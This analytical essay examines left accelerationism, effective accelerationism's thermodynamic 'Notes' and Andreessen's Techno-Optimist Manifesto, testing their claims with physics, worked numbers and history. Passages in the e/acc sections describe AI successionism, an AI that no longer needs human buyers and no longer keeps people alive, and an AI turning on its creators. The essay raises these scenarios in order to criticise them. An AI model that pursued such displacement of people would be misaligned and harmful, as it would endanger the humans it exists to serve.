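The political theorists Srnicek and Williams (2013) tried to reclaim accelerationism for the left in *#Accelerate Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics*. They begin with climate breakdown, shortages of water and energy, and the austerity that followed the 2008 crash. They think the left had no answer to these crises because it had stopped imagining a future. In their view, unions could only limit the damage, social democrats wanted to return to a post-war economy whose conditions had disappeared, and protesters spent their energy on their own procedures.

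Srnicek and Williams credit Land with understanding the dynamism of capitalism better than anyone, but say he "confuses speed with acceleration". By speed they mean moving faster under rules that never change, above all the rule that production must make a profit. To them, acceleration also involves finding out where to go. A phone company that releases a new model every six months instead of every year has gained speed. If its engineers worked instead on machines that gave everyone a three-day weekend, that would be acceleration, because the goal would also have changed. "Steering" might have been a better word, since most people use "acceleration" to mean going faster.

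Williams connects the distinction to two kinds of freedom. Land wants negative freedom, or freedom from interference, for capital. Williams wants positive freedom for people, which is the ability to set their own goals and reach them. He calls this project "inhuman" too, but only in the sense that reason should govern human impulses, not that machines should replace humans.

The manifesto also returns to Deleuze and Guattari's view that capitalism restrains what it frees. Its main example is that Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan combined deregulation with old-fashioned family values. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Land can reply that politicians imposed the restraints. Patents and monopolies, which Srnicek and Williams also mention, are a better example because firms themselves use the law to slow their rivals.

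The 2013 manifesto reserves its harshest criticism for "folk politics", its term for the left's preference for local projects, direct action and decisions by general assembly. It argues that a camp in a city square cannot do much to global finance, which is neither local nor visible. It accuses activists of settling for the feeling that "at least we have done something". It also says that "secrecy, verticality, and exclusion" have a place in politics, and that democracy means collective self-mastery rather than any particular procedure. This is one of the less convincing parts of the manifesto, because people will find it difficult to govern themselves collectively if their leaders exclude them and keep secrets from them.

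Srnicek and Williams's plans for capitalism follow the development reading of Marx. They quote Lenin's remark about large-scale capitalist engineering and describe existing infrastructure as "a springboard to launch towards post-capitalism". They would keep factories, logistics networks and economic models but use them for common purposes. One of their precedents is Cybersyn, a Chilean project of the early 1970s that connected state factories by telex to a control room in Santiago until a military coup ended it in 1973. Because they want to build on existing infrastructure, they do not want collapse, which they see as a danger that capitalism is bringing closer.

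### Are the demands of 2015 gradual reform?

The manifesto proposes few policies. Srnicek and Williams supplied some in *Inventing the Future* (2015), which makes four demands: automate as much work as possible, shorten the working week, pay everyone a generous, unconditional basic income, and weaken the belief that people have to earn their living by hard work.

The first three demands are meant to reinforce each other. If people have an income without a job, they can turn down bad work, and a shorter week reduces the supply of labour further. Employers then have to pay more, so they have more reason to buy machines, and the machines make it possible to shorten the week again. Srnicek and Williams have built their own positive feedback loop, and it has the same weakness as Land's. It keeps going only if employers respond to higher wages mostly by automating, and some will move abroad or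 close instead.

All of this looks a lot like gradual reform. A parliament can shorten the working week by two hours, see what happens and then decide about the next two, much as British workers won their ten-hour day. Finland tried a basic income in 2017 and 2018 by paying 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month. Nobody has to seize power, and a later government can undo each measure. Only the generous income would be hard to introduce in small steps. Paying some 55 million British adults £10,000 each would cost £550 billion a year, more than two-fifths of all government spending.

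Srnicek and Williams call their demands "non-reformist reforms", meaning changes that people can win under capitalism but that push beyond it. Luxemburg would have recognised the idea. Srnicek and Williams differ from ameliorists over what should follow a successful reform. Suppose a modest basic income ended poverty, and people were then content to keep capitalism. An ameliorist would be pleased and might well stop there. Srnicek and Williams would consider it only a partial success, because they wanted the income to lead beyond capitalism. The economist Milton Friedman, who admired free markets, also supported a guaranteed minimum income, so the same measure can fit very different plans.

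The book also dropped the word "accelerationism". Srnicek explained that the term had become too popular, and that arguing for a shorter working week means arguing "for people's lives to slow down". The idea that faster machines should let people live more slowly is probably the clearest answer anyone on the left has given to what speed is for. The Labour politician Jon Cruddas praised the book's ambition in 2018 but thought it neglected the humanism that a left-wing project needs.

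### Whether technology can do without capitalism

Monoskop, an online archive, lists seven blog posts Land wrote about the manifesto in February and March 2014. His main objection, which he repeated in 2017, is that Srnicek and Williams can want technology without capitalism only because they have drawn an artificial line between the two. Anything that keeps society accelerating "will necessarily, or by essence, be capital", he writes. A successful left accelerationism would therefore still be capitalism.

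As it stands, this is only a definition. If "capital" means whatever speeds up technology, then the Soviet space programme was capital, and Srnicek and Williams could accept the label without changing their position. Land has a better argument. He accuses them of wanting Leninism without the New Economic Policy, the partial return to markets that Lenin allowed in 1921 after strict state control had helped to wreck the Russian economy. His accusation rests on the factual claim that no society has kept up rapid innovation for long without competition and profit. Compact's *the dialectic of dark enlightenment* attributes a related claim to him, that capitalism has absorbed every attempt to go beyond it.

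History supports part of this. The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit but fell far behind in computers and consumer goods. But governments also paid for the early internet and the moon landings, neither of which had to make a profit. Land could answer that the American government was spending taxes from a capitalist economy. That is true, but it also means that a state can redirect technology on a large scale without stopping the growth that pays for it, which is much of what a moderate version of the manifesto requires.

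Srnicek and Williams claim the opposite, that capitalism now holds innovation back. They complain that people expected space travel and a three-hour working day and got only "marginally better consumer gadgetry". Williams wrote in the same year that the engine Land relied on "has run dry". Fillip's *decapitalism left scarcity and the state* objects that Srnicek and Williams forget who makes the gadgets. The workers who assemble a phone experience capitalism's speed very differently from the people who buy it, and may already find it fast enough.

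The complaint about gadgets was plausible in 2013 but is much weaker now. Private companies have since built AI systems that very few people expected so soon, and the *New Yorker* article credits the construction of AI infrastructure with almost 40 per cent of American economic growth in 2025. Williams was wrong to think that capitalism had stopped innovating, but it has not delivered the three-hour day or shown that it will invent whatever people most need. Profit still favours inventions that someone can sell over those that are merely useful, which is why drug companies have invested so little in new antibiotics.

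### A corpse on the left

Noys came across Land's work in the early 1990s while writing a thesis on the French writer Georges Bataille. He explains in *Malign Velocities* (2014) that he disagreed with it from the start. In his preface to the new edition, published in November 2025, he asks why anyone should still kick "the corpse of accelerationism". Noys thinks the movement has faded, especially on the left, where what remains has become sober and restrained, but that the right-wing version persists.

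He blames the failure on how accelerationists thought about technology. They were right to criticise the left's fear of machines, he writes, but mostly replaced it with an equally uncritical enthusiasm. He also finds Nietzsche's taste for will and myth in the left-wing version as well as in Land's. That seems unfair to Williams, who wanted reason to rule over impulse and made this one of his main objections to Land.

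Noys is right that few people on the left now call themselves accelerationists. Land wrote in 2017 that left accelerationism had turned back into traditional socialism. But its ideas have lasted better than its name. People who have never heard of the manifesto argue for a four-day week and a basic income as ordinary reforms.

The right-wing version still has followers. In February 2026 about a hundred people came to a mansion in San Francisco to hear Land talk with Yarvin, and many of those who stayed to question him said they worked for AI companies. Someone asked what the point of having children was if humanity was doomed. The musician Grimes asked whether people could direct AI towards human ends or whether it would eat the universe. Land predicted that AI would persuade her that "technology eating the universe is more beautiful".

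Most people who have borrowed from Land do not go that far. Supporters of e/acc adopted his idea of a runaway loop of markets and machines but generally expect it to benefit humanity. Neo-Nazis took the idea of pushing society to breaking point but want to restore an imagined past afterwards. Lê points out that Land in the 1990s had no interest in such a return or in preserving any human population.

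## The founding texts of effective accelerationism, 2022

Effective accelerationism began in early 2022 with a few pseudonymous Twitter users who met in the site's live audio rooms at three or four in the morning. The diyhpl.us transcript *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023) records Bayeslord, one of the founders, recalling that five to twenty people used to take part. In May 2022, four users writing as Beff Jezos, bayeslord, zestular and creatine cycle set out the idea in a newsletter. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* quotes the tweet in which Jezos announced the movement as a direct product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", and reports that he admitted it was a bit of a "shitpost".

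The name made fun of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible using evidence and reasoning. Many effective altruists feared that advanced AI could wipe out humanity and wanted companies to develop it cautiously. Jezos and his friends "decided to troll them a bit", so one of them replaced "altruism" with "acceleration".

"Beff Jezos" is a play on Jeff Bezos. In December 2023 *Forbes* revealed that the person using the name was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) reports that his start-up, Extropic, had raised about $14 million to develop a new kind of chip for running AI models. Verdon therefore stood to gain if companies built AI quickly, which is a reason to check his arguments but not to dismiss them.

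The founders kept their ideas vague, which makes their claims harder to check. Bayeslord said they did not want to spend their time writing "50,000 word lesswrong rebuttals" (LessWrong is a forum where people have long debated the dangers of AI), and found that saying little gave critics less to attack. Verdon said he wanted to "spread a viral ideology of positivity" among talented friends who had become depressed by predictions of doom. He had been through something similar himself. He said the thought that the universe may eventually run out of usable energy can leave a physicist feeling that nothing has a point. Trying to understand the forces that produced life and intelligence had pulled him out of it.

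The movement's texts turn these forces into a theory. In *E/acc rising*, Santiago Cortés quotes a manifesto that describes the universe as "an optimization process creating life which constantly expands" and the engine of technocapitalism as something that "cannot be stopped". Jezos and bayeslord published the fullest statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, on 10 July 2022, calling it a "physics-first view" of the movement.

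### The argument of the *Notes*

Verdon and bayeslord wrote the *Notes* as a long string of bullet points. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Life began through dissipative adaptation, a process that the physicist Jeremy England has described. Matter rearranges itself so that it takes in more energy from its surroundings.
2. The universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy, which is roughly disorder.
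3. Many copies of an organism use up free energy faster than one does. This is why life replicates, and evolution is a special case of the same process.
4. Intelligence does the work of evolution on a shorter timescale. A species may need thousands of years to adapt to a new food, but an intelligent animal can learn where to find it in an afternoon. Consciousness appears once intelligence passes some threshold.
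5. States and companies are "meta-organisms" made up of many people. Under capitalism they compete for resources, and the ones that are useful to civilisation get more. Capitalism is therefore a form of intelligence too.
6. Planners cannot control such a complicated system. Their information is incomplete and their models are crude, and they suppress the variety that allows the system to adapt.
7. When a new technology appears, people should let the market find uses for it. They should also help the whole process go faster, towards the technocapital singularity.
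8. In doing so they follow the "will of the universe", which leads to bigger and smarter civilisations that spread beyond the solar system. The minds in them will not need to be biological.

A footnote credits Nick Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. The appeal to thermodynamics gives e/acc its own character. Verdon later wrote that his opponents were building "an artificial god in the human image", while he was working for "the thermodynamic god that created us".

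### What England's physics supports

According to the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of a closed system increases until the system reaches equilibrium. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *What's the deal with effective accelerationism (e/acc)* gives the example of a gas that starts in one corner of a box. The molecules move about at random until they fill the box, because there are vastly more ways for them to be spread out than bunched together. Living things are consistent with this law, even though a cat is much more orderly than its food. They draw on energy from outside, as *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (Marsh, 2022) explains, and total entropy still goes up.

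England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, worked out the least heat that something must give off when it copies itself:

Q/kT ≥ ln(1/p) − ΔS

Here Q is the heat, kT is roughly the energy of one random molecular jolt at temperature T, and ΔS is the change in entropy inside the system. The letter p is the probability that the process runs backwards in the same length of time, so that one of the copies falls apart into its ingredients. A durable copy is very unlikely to fall apart, so p is tiny and the minimum heat is large.

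England applied this to the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which can divide in 20 minutes and has protein bonds that last about 600 years. He calculated that the durability of the bonds and the speed of division alone require it to give off about 75 kT of heat per bond. It gives off about 220 kT, less than three times as much.

The formula sets a minimum for the heat living things must produce, but it doesn't imply that they tend to produce more. *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019), a review of the field, summarises England's result as showing that giving off more heat allows faster growth. This means that extra heat makes faster growth possible, not that it will happen. England was impressed by how little heat *E. coli* wastes, and wrote that a bacterium producing half as much would be close to the limit of what is possible. The *Notes* describe turning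 free energy into entropy faster as "more optimal", a standard by which the bacterium's efficiency would be a defect.

Dissipative adaptation is a later and bolder idea. England argued that matter under a steady drive from outside, such as sunlight, can drift in one direction and end up in arrangements that look well adapted to the drive. A ball on a bumpy surface that is constantly shaken behaves in much the same way. Occasionally a push carries the ball over a ridge, and it loses the energy as heat when it lands, so it is unlikely to get back. Over time it reaches places it could get to only by absorbing a lot of energy.

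The founders say that this follows from the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", a name that combines three separate results. The most relevant, by the physicist Gavin Crooks, compares a process with the same process in reverse. If a change gives off heat equal to 10 kT, it is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse, because e¹⁰ is about 22,000. This ratio grows exponentially with the heat given off, but it does not determine which of two quite different futures is more likely.

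Perunov, Marsland and England (2014) took up that harder problem in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*. In their equation, the relative likelihood of two outcomes depends on how many microscopic arrangements each outcome covers, how high the barriers on the way to it are, how much heat the system gives off on average as it gets there, and how much that heat fluctuates. More heat makes an outcome more likely if the other three factors are equal. Perunov and his colleagues also argue that systems generally tend towards states that form by absorbing and dissipating energy unusually reliably, so the idea predates Verdon. But he left out the other three factors, any of which can outweigh the heat.

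Even the more careful version is disputed. Marsh calls dissipative adaptation "still somewhat controversial", because a path can be far likelier than its own reverse without being likelier than a different path. He cites a computer simulation by England and two colleagues in which a toy chemical system absorbed a lot of energy but ended in states less able to absorb it than the ones before. *Emergence of energy-avoiding and energy-seeking behaviours in nonequilibrium dissipative quantum systems* (2022) also deals with driven matter that can either seek or avoid energy. The broader principle that systems maximise the rate at which they produce entropy has had some successes, including a rough match with temperatures in the Earth's atmosphere. But according to *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026), physicists have not generally accepted it, because precise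 and repeatable experiments are lacking.

None of this work shows a tendency towards intelligence. England's 2012 paper is about bacteria and RNA. Perunov and his colleagues point out that blue whales and phytoplankton flourish in the same ocean and depend on each other, so it is meaningless to ask which is fitter. A whale has one of the largest brains on Earth, but phytoplankton have none, and neither do most other organisms after nearly four billion years of evolution.

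Some things also turn free energy into entropy quickly without any intelligence. A forest fire can release in a day the energy that trees took decades to store. A defender of the *Notes* could reply that a fire stops when it runs out of wood, while an intelligent species seeks out coal, uranium and eventually other stars, so intelligence produces more entropy in the long run. That may be true, but it is a forecast about intelligent species and doesn't follow from England's equations. Some supporters seem to recognize this gap. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) agrees that people should align themselves with the will of the universe, but predicts that explaining life and consciousness will take new physics.

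### Fisher's theorem with numbers

The founders base their case for free markets on a result from biology, which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930 and called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. In the version given in the *Notes*, the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, a measure of how much its members differ.

Suppose a population has three equally common types, and that fitness is the number of offspring each member leaves before it dies.

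| Fitness | Number before | Number after one round | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100 | 100 | 30.3% |
| 1.1 | 100 | 110 | 33.3% |
| 1.2 | 100 | 120 | 36.4% |

At the start the mean fitness is 1.1. The types differ from the mean by −0.1, 0 and 0.1, so the variance, which is the average of the squared differences, is 0.0067. After one round the fittest type has become more common, and the mean has risen to 1.106. The increase of about 0.006 is the variance divided by the mean, as the theorem predicts.

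If every member had a fitness of 1.1, the variance would be zero and selection could not raise the mean. If the types were twice as far apart, at 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3, the mean would rise four times as fast. Verdon meant this when he said in the 2023 discussion that "if you want to go fast you have to embrace variance". He thinks the theorem applies to companies, cultures and products as well as animals. A regulator who makes every company do the same thing removes the differences that selection needs.

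But the theorem describes how fast mean fitness rises, not how high it is. If the weakest type in the table had a fitness of 0.8 instead of 1.0, the variance would be more than four times as large and the mean would rise much faster, from 1.03 to 1.06. This population would still be less fit than the original one, whose mean rose from 1.1 to 1.106. Selection also reduces variance. After 50 rounds, nearly 99 per cent of the original population would belong to the fittest type. Improvement would then almost stop until someone or something produced a fitter one.

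The calculation assumes that conditions stay the same. If the climate changed after the first round and the two types swapped their values of 1.2 and 1.0, the mean would be 1.094, and selection would have left the population slightly less suited to its surroundings than it was at the start. This does not weaken the founders' argument much. They are right that variety is a form of insurance, since a varied population can recover from such a change, unlike a uniform one.

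Harm to others is a more serious omission. Suppose a factory that dumps its waste in the river grows 10 per cent faster than one that treats it, but once every factory dumps, the ruined water lowers everyone's growth by 30 per cent of what it was with a clean river. Dumpers outgrow the others at every stage, so competition spreads dumping to every factory, and growth falls from 1.0 to 0.8 (1.1 minus 0.3). Fisher's theorem covers only the change that selection brings about directly, and leaves out the damage that the winners do to the conditions everyone lives in.

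In biology, "fitter" means only leaving more descendants. Bacteria that resist antibiotics are fitter than those that don't, which is bad for their hosts. If a company's fitness is how fast it grows, then a gambling app that keeps its users up all night may be fitter than one that lets them sleep. Markets do better than natural selection here, since customers can usually refuse to buy what harms them. But this depends on customers knowing about the harm and being the ones who suffer it, and neither condition is part of the theorem.

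### The case against planning

Fisher is only one basis for the argument against top-down control. Planners have only partial information, which the *Notes* say loses detail as it passes up a hierarchy. If the people at the top are corrupt, everything below them suffers. Even a government with complete information would have to simplify it into models that people can understand, and the economy is too chaotic for such models to predict well. Bayeslord said in 2023 that writing rules for next week might be feasible, but that writing them for "thousands or millions of years" was laughable.

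This argument has considerable merit, and economists such as Friedrich Hayek made much the same case against central planning long before e/acc existed. But regulation rarely requires a model of the whole economy. To ban lead in petrol, a government only needed to know that lead poisons children and that engines could run without it. And if complexity prevents anyone from foreseeing what a new rule will do in a thousand years, it also undermines the founders' forecast that unregulated markets will fill the galaxy with conscious minds.

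Verdon's favourite example was the response to Covid-19. China imposed one policy on the whole country, while American states tried different ones and could learn from each other. He said this had let the United States find the best trade-off sooner. Different policies did make it possible to compare results, but the claim of success is doubtful. More than a million Americans died, and several countries with firmer national policies, such as South Korea and Australia, lost a far smaller share of their people. The virus also crossed state borders, so one state's failed policy harmed its neighbours too.

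Bayeslord came to e/acc through an argument about technologies that might be too dangerous for trial and error, because a single failure could leave no one to learn from it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if a discovery made it easy for a small group to destroy civilisation. He concluded that only very extensive surveillance and much stronger global governance could prevent this destruction. Bayeslord read this as a recommendation, saw effective altruists gaining money and influence, and decided that he did not "want to live in a panopticon".

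This is a reasonable thing to fear, and the pandemic had made it easier to imagine. But the fear doesn't show that Bostrom was wrong about the danger. Someone who rejects surveillance on that scale has to find another way to deal with technologies that could cause irreversible disasters, or show that such technologies are unlikely to exist.

### From what nature favours to what is good

Even if England's equations did show that the universe tends towards smarter civilisations, it would not follow that people should help. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume pointed out that writers often move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining how one leads to the other. A reader made the same objection in a comment under the *Notes*, imagining a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but refuses because it is the will of the universe that she should die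 and return the nitrogen and phosphorus in her body to the soil. The doctor is right that her body would return these nutrients to the soil, but no one would accept that as a reason to refuse treatment.

The missing premise would have to be that whatever the universe favours is good. But that premise would also justify slowing down AI if every government in the world agreed to do so tomorrow and kept to it, because the universe would apparently have favoured the slowdown. Verdon and bayeslord would answer that the slowdown could not last, because adaptive systems beat static ones on long enough timescales. But then they are using a prediction about who wins to decide what is right, and the doctor could do the same, since everyone eventually dies.

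Their main reply is that higher intelligence gives a company or a country an advantage over its rivals, so it will be "naturally statistically favored", and anyone who resists will lose to someone who doesn't. This can be a good practical reason to keep up. For example, a newspaper that refused to use computers in 1990 would have gone out of business.

It is a much weaker reason to want the race. A professional cyclist who refused drugs in the 1990s was likely to lose to cyclists who took them. That did not make doping good, and the sport introduced tests so that honest riders could compete. The reply shows what happens to people who hold back alone, but it doesn't rule out holding back together, as governments did when they agreed to phase out refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. Agreement may be much harder to reach on AI than on refrigerants, because countries expect to gain much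 more from AI. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025) makes a related complaint, that the movement's choice between accelerating and dying subordinates human dignity to a technological imperative "framed as inevitable".

The founders also have a reply that avoids Hume's objection. They call life and intelligence a "very special state of matter" and want to preserve and spread it. Someone who values consciousness for its own sake doesn't have to derive that value from thermodynamics, and can treat the physics only as evidence that the goal is achievable. But then the argument no longer relies on the will of the universe. People would have to discuss how much consciousness matters compared with other things they care about, such as the lives of those who already exist.

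Other supporters defend e/acc mainly for its benefits to people. Anton, a participant in the 2023 discussion, said that for most of history people lived in misery, with starvation and death in childbirth, and that technology, not worrying, had ended this. He is right about the history, since in most societies before 1800 nearly half of all children died before they grew up, and today about one in twenty-five dies before the age of five. This is probably the best argument for e/acc, and it doesn't depend on physics. The LessWrong commenter who described the gas in the box could not see how thermodynamics led to a social mission, and suggested that e/acc talk about *Star Trek* instead.

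Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* describes both e/acc and effective altruism as a "thin philosophical veneer" on Silicon Valley's old impulses. This may well be true of some investors who put "e/acc" next to their names, but the accuracy of the figures on child mortality doesn't depend on who cites them.

### Energy as the measure of progress

Verdon has set the movement the goal of climbing the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 to classify civilisations by how much energy they use. A Type I civilisation can use energy on the scale of a planet, a Type II civilisation on that of a star and a Type III civilisation on that of a galaxy.

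Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts. The Sun gives off about 19 trillion times as much, or 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. If energy use grew by 2 per cent a year, it would reach the Sun's whole output in about 1,500 years, or in a little under 800 at 4 per cent. A small difference in growth can change the date by centuries, which helps explain why people with this goal resent every delay.

Energy use is a flawed measure of progress because it doesn't count gains in efficiency. An LED lamp gives the same light as an old bulb for about a sixth of the electricity, so replacing every old bulb in the world would lower measured progress unless people used the saved electricity for something else. Energy use and human welfare have mostly risen together over the past two centuries, but either can grow without the other.

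A second commenter in the LessWrong thread gives an unkind explanation of how the measure could have become the goal. People notice that the things they like tend to go along with more energy and entropy. They start using energy as a stand-in for those things, then forget that it is one and pursue it even where it leads away from what they liked. The commenter suspects that a committed supporter would accept this description but reply that entropy was the goal all along, and that human beings strayed from it when they developed a desire for love and friendship.

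### Stagnation as the catastrophe

E/acc favours improvement and expects a lot of it, but not from planned steps. Verdon wants "local control loops", by which he means companies that notice a problem, try to solve it and make money if they succeed. An ameliorist would recognise this as trial and error and might be happy to leave most products to it. But Verdon leaves the checking to customers and investors, while an ameliorist would add inspectors, courts and voters who can change the rules.

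The founders' disagreement with AI safety advocates is narrower than their slogans suggest. They accept that engineers should make AI systems reliable, but object when someone uses the dangers as a reason to slow everybody down. According to The New Atlantis, when people accused the movement of opposing AI safety research, bayeslord replied that "reliability engineering is valuable work" and that he did not want to see another tweet claiming otherwise, though he still wanted the "apocalyptoids" to lose.

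The aim of e/acc is speed, which makes it more straightforward than the accelerationism of Land or the left. When the investor Marc Andreessen joined the founders for the 2023 discussion, he contrasted himself with accelerationists on the left and right who want to "break things". He said he wanted acceleration because people needed more technology and economic growth, and Verdon agreed.

In their view, the catastrophe has already been going on for fifty years. Andreessen dated it to the 1970s, when growth slowed and politics became, as he saw it, a fight over shares of a fixed amount. Verdon found the lack of progress in theoretical physics since then "heartbreaking". The *Notes* call keeping civilisation as it is "a recipe for catastrophic failure", partly because a society that stops adapting will eventually meet something it cannot cope with.

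This plan does not aim at social collapse. Collapse would close laboratories and chip factories and cut energy use, so by Verdon's own measure it would be among the worst possible outcomes. But he accepts a greater chance of it. More variance means "more potential for downside, sure", he said, but also more potential for upside. e/acc is therefore one of the views that regard collapse as regrettable but worth risking. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how likely collapse is and what would be lost by delaying.

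At one point in the discussion Verdon came closer to praising hardship. He said that when selection was severe, as in the Middle Ages, cultures that produced growth came to dominate, but that modern societies are so rich that bad cultures survive. He thought the economic downturn then under way was already producing better companies. The historical evidence does not support him, since income per person hardly grew for most of the Middle Ages and took off only in societies that were already fairly rich. In any case, he wanted leaner companies and would presumably have been just as pleased to get them in a boom.

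### Whether e/acc accepts the end of humanity

According to the *Notes*, e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Substrate here means the material a mind runs on, which is brain tissue in people and would be silicon in a computer. Verdon counts himself among the movement's post-humanists, who think consciousness must move into other materials to reach the stars. The encyclopedia article *Effective accelerationism* quotes the founders' hope of "creating unthinkable next-generation lifeforms".

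A person can be indifferent to whether minds are biological without being indifferent to people. Someone who hopes to copy their own mind into a computer and live for a million years has no allegiance to biology but strongly wants to survive. Someone else might want conscious machines to settle other planets while human beings stay on Earth. Neither has accepted the end of humanity. A third person, however, might be content for machines to replace human beings completely, provided the universe then contained more intelligence.

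The 2022 argument gives no reason to prefer the first two outcomes to the third. By its standard, an outcome is better if there is more intelligence controlling more energy, and existing people have no special claim. If humans and machines needed the same resources, and the machines could use them to support more thought, the argument implies that the machines should have them. Verdon and bayeslord add that humans exist only because earlier species did not fear "evolutionary forks". But an ancestral ape had no reason to welcome its replacement by humans, and many forks left both branches alive.

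Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) places e/acc in the history of AI successionism, the view that AI is humanity's rightful heir. Vox reads Verdon as wanting AI as fast as possible "even at the expense of humanity". The article also reports that after a successionist symposium in New York in September 2025, a researcher from a major AI company said that "on the cosmic level" he was "okay with" human beings not surviving, because AI had learnt from their writing and the human spirit would live on in it.

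This goes beyond what the *Notes* require every supporter to believe. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator and has endorsed e/acc, insists that its supporters "care deeply for creating as much human abundance as possible", in a tweet quoted in Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023). Turing Church notes that Verdon calls e/acc a framework that other people can adapt. Tan and the successionists can both support faster AI development as long as AI makes people better off. If AI began to threaten people, Tan would have a reason to slow it down that a strict follower of the will of the universe would lack.

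The defense that this conflict will never arise depends on AI needing human customers. A defender can say that killing billions of conscious beings would set consciousness back, and that AI companies in a free market earn their money by serving people. But a machine that could run its own mines and factories would no longer depend on human buyers, and the *Notes* give no other reason why it should keep people alive.

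The founders' goal is also at risk if the machines turn out not to be conscious. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* explains that many longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, also hope for a universe full of conscious beings. They are cautious because an AI that turned on its creators could leave the universe lifeless. Verdon and bayeslord dismiss the worry about unconscious machines in one line, writing that "zombie" intelligences would be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage" to conscious ones.

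They give no evidence for this, and it is far from obvious. Consciousness may have helped animals survive, but there may be other, more efficient ways to do what it does. Computers already do arithmetic and play chess better than any person, and few people think a chess program has experiences. If unconscious machines proved more efficient, the competition that Verdon wants to speed up would select for them, and energy use could reach Type III with no conscious beings left.

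## The Techno-Optimist Manifesto and accelerationist politics, 2023 to 2026

Effective accelerationism gained its best-known advocate on 16 October 2023, when the investor Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on the website of his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The essay has about 5,200 words and 108 separate statements, according to the encyclopedia article *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Its list of "patron saints" begins with Beff Jezos and bayeslord and also includes Nick Land, Adam Smith and Andy Warhol. Andreessen (2023) left out the founders' arguments from thermodynamics and argued mostly from economics, which makes his claims easier to test.

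### Growth, markets and AI

Andreessen thinks growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, so in the long run he relies on technology. He wants markets to develop it because, as Hayek argued, no planner can collect everything that buyers and sellers know. He borrows Land's idea of a self-reinforcing loop of markets and machines, calls it the "techno-capital machine", and wants people to deliberately speed it up.

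He also believes that "everything good is downstream of growth" and that a society without it slides into infighting, collapse and death. The second claim is exaggerated. Japan's economy has grown very slowly since the early 1990s, yet life expectancy there has risen by about five years and murder is extremely rare. But Japan was already rich, and a poor country that stopped growing would have much more to lose.

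Andreessen's best statistic is the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create. Everyone else gets the rest, largely through lower prices. This is a good answer to people who think inventors mostly get rich at their customers' expense, but it also weakens the case for leaving innovation to markets. Suppose an invention would cost £10 million to develop and be worth £100 million to society. At 2 per cent, the inventor would receive £2 million and so lose £8 million, and no investor would pay for it. Economists have long used this gap between the inventor's return and society's to argue for public research funding.

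Andreessen answers the fear that AI will take people's jobs with David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because the lawyer's time is scarce and better spent on legal work. But Andreessen also wants to make intelligence "too cheap to meter". If another AI lawyer cost a few pence an hour, nobody would pay a person much more than that to save an AI lawyer an hour of work. Even if comparative advantage guarantees people a job, the wage may be too low to live on. Falling prices would make up for only part of the lost income if land and energy stayed expensive.

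Andreessen wants to raise everyone to American levels of energy use and then multiply the total by 1,000. Americans use about 10 kilowatts each, so eight billion people at that level would use 80 trillion watts, and a thousand times as much would equal about two-thirds of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. Nearly all of this energy would end up as heat. If it came from nuclear fission and fusion, as he proposes, the heat would warm the planet by more than 30°C even with no carbon emissions, so people would have to use most of the energy in space.

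Andreessen writes that any slowdown of AI "will cost lives" and that such preventable deaths are "a form of murder". Few people accept that failing to save someone is murder, since this would make murderers of everyone who buys luxuries instead of donating malaria nets. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism, made his name by arguing that failing to save someone is closer to murder than most people think. If Andreessen means it, he must also count the people killed by hasty AI development, and estimate the deaths from both delay and haste.

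### The list of enemies

Andreessen says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He alleges a sixty-year campaign "against technology and against life" under such names as existential risk, sustainability, tech ethics, trust and safety, and risk management. Including risk management is strange for an investor, since venture capital firms manage risk themselves by spreading their money over many start-ups.

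Andreessen's strongest argument is against the precautionary principle, the rule that a technology should be held back until there is good evidence that it is safe. His claim that the principle was meant to stop civilian nuclear power is doubtful, because it owes more to West German laws on air pollution and other environmental damage. But he is right that caution about nuclear power has killed people. Coal causes hundreds of times as many deaths as nuclear power per unit of electricity, mainly through air pollution, and countries that gave up on reactors burned more of it.

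But caution has saved people too. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere, but very few in the United States. The two cases support setting safety rules by comparing their harms and benefits. The Techno-Optimist Manifesto makes this hard to do by declaring risk management an enemy.

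### Human welfare as the goal

The 2022 *Notes* professed no particular allegiance to biological life, but Andreessen writes of the techno-capital machine that "It serves us". He measures its success by falling prices and hopes it will support 50 billion people or more. He also thinks markets should pay for a welfare system that protects the vulnerable, though not for a universal basic income, which he says would turn people into "zoo animals". Harm to people therefore counts against his programme in a way that it does not count against the *Notes*' aim of following the will of the universe.

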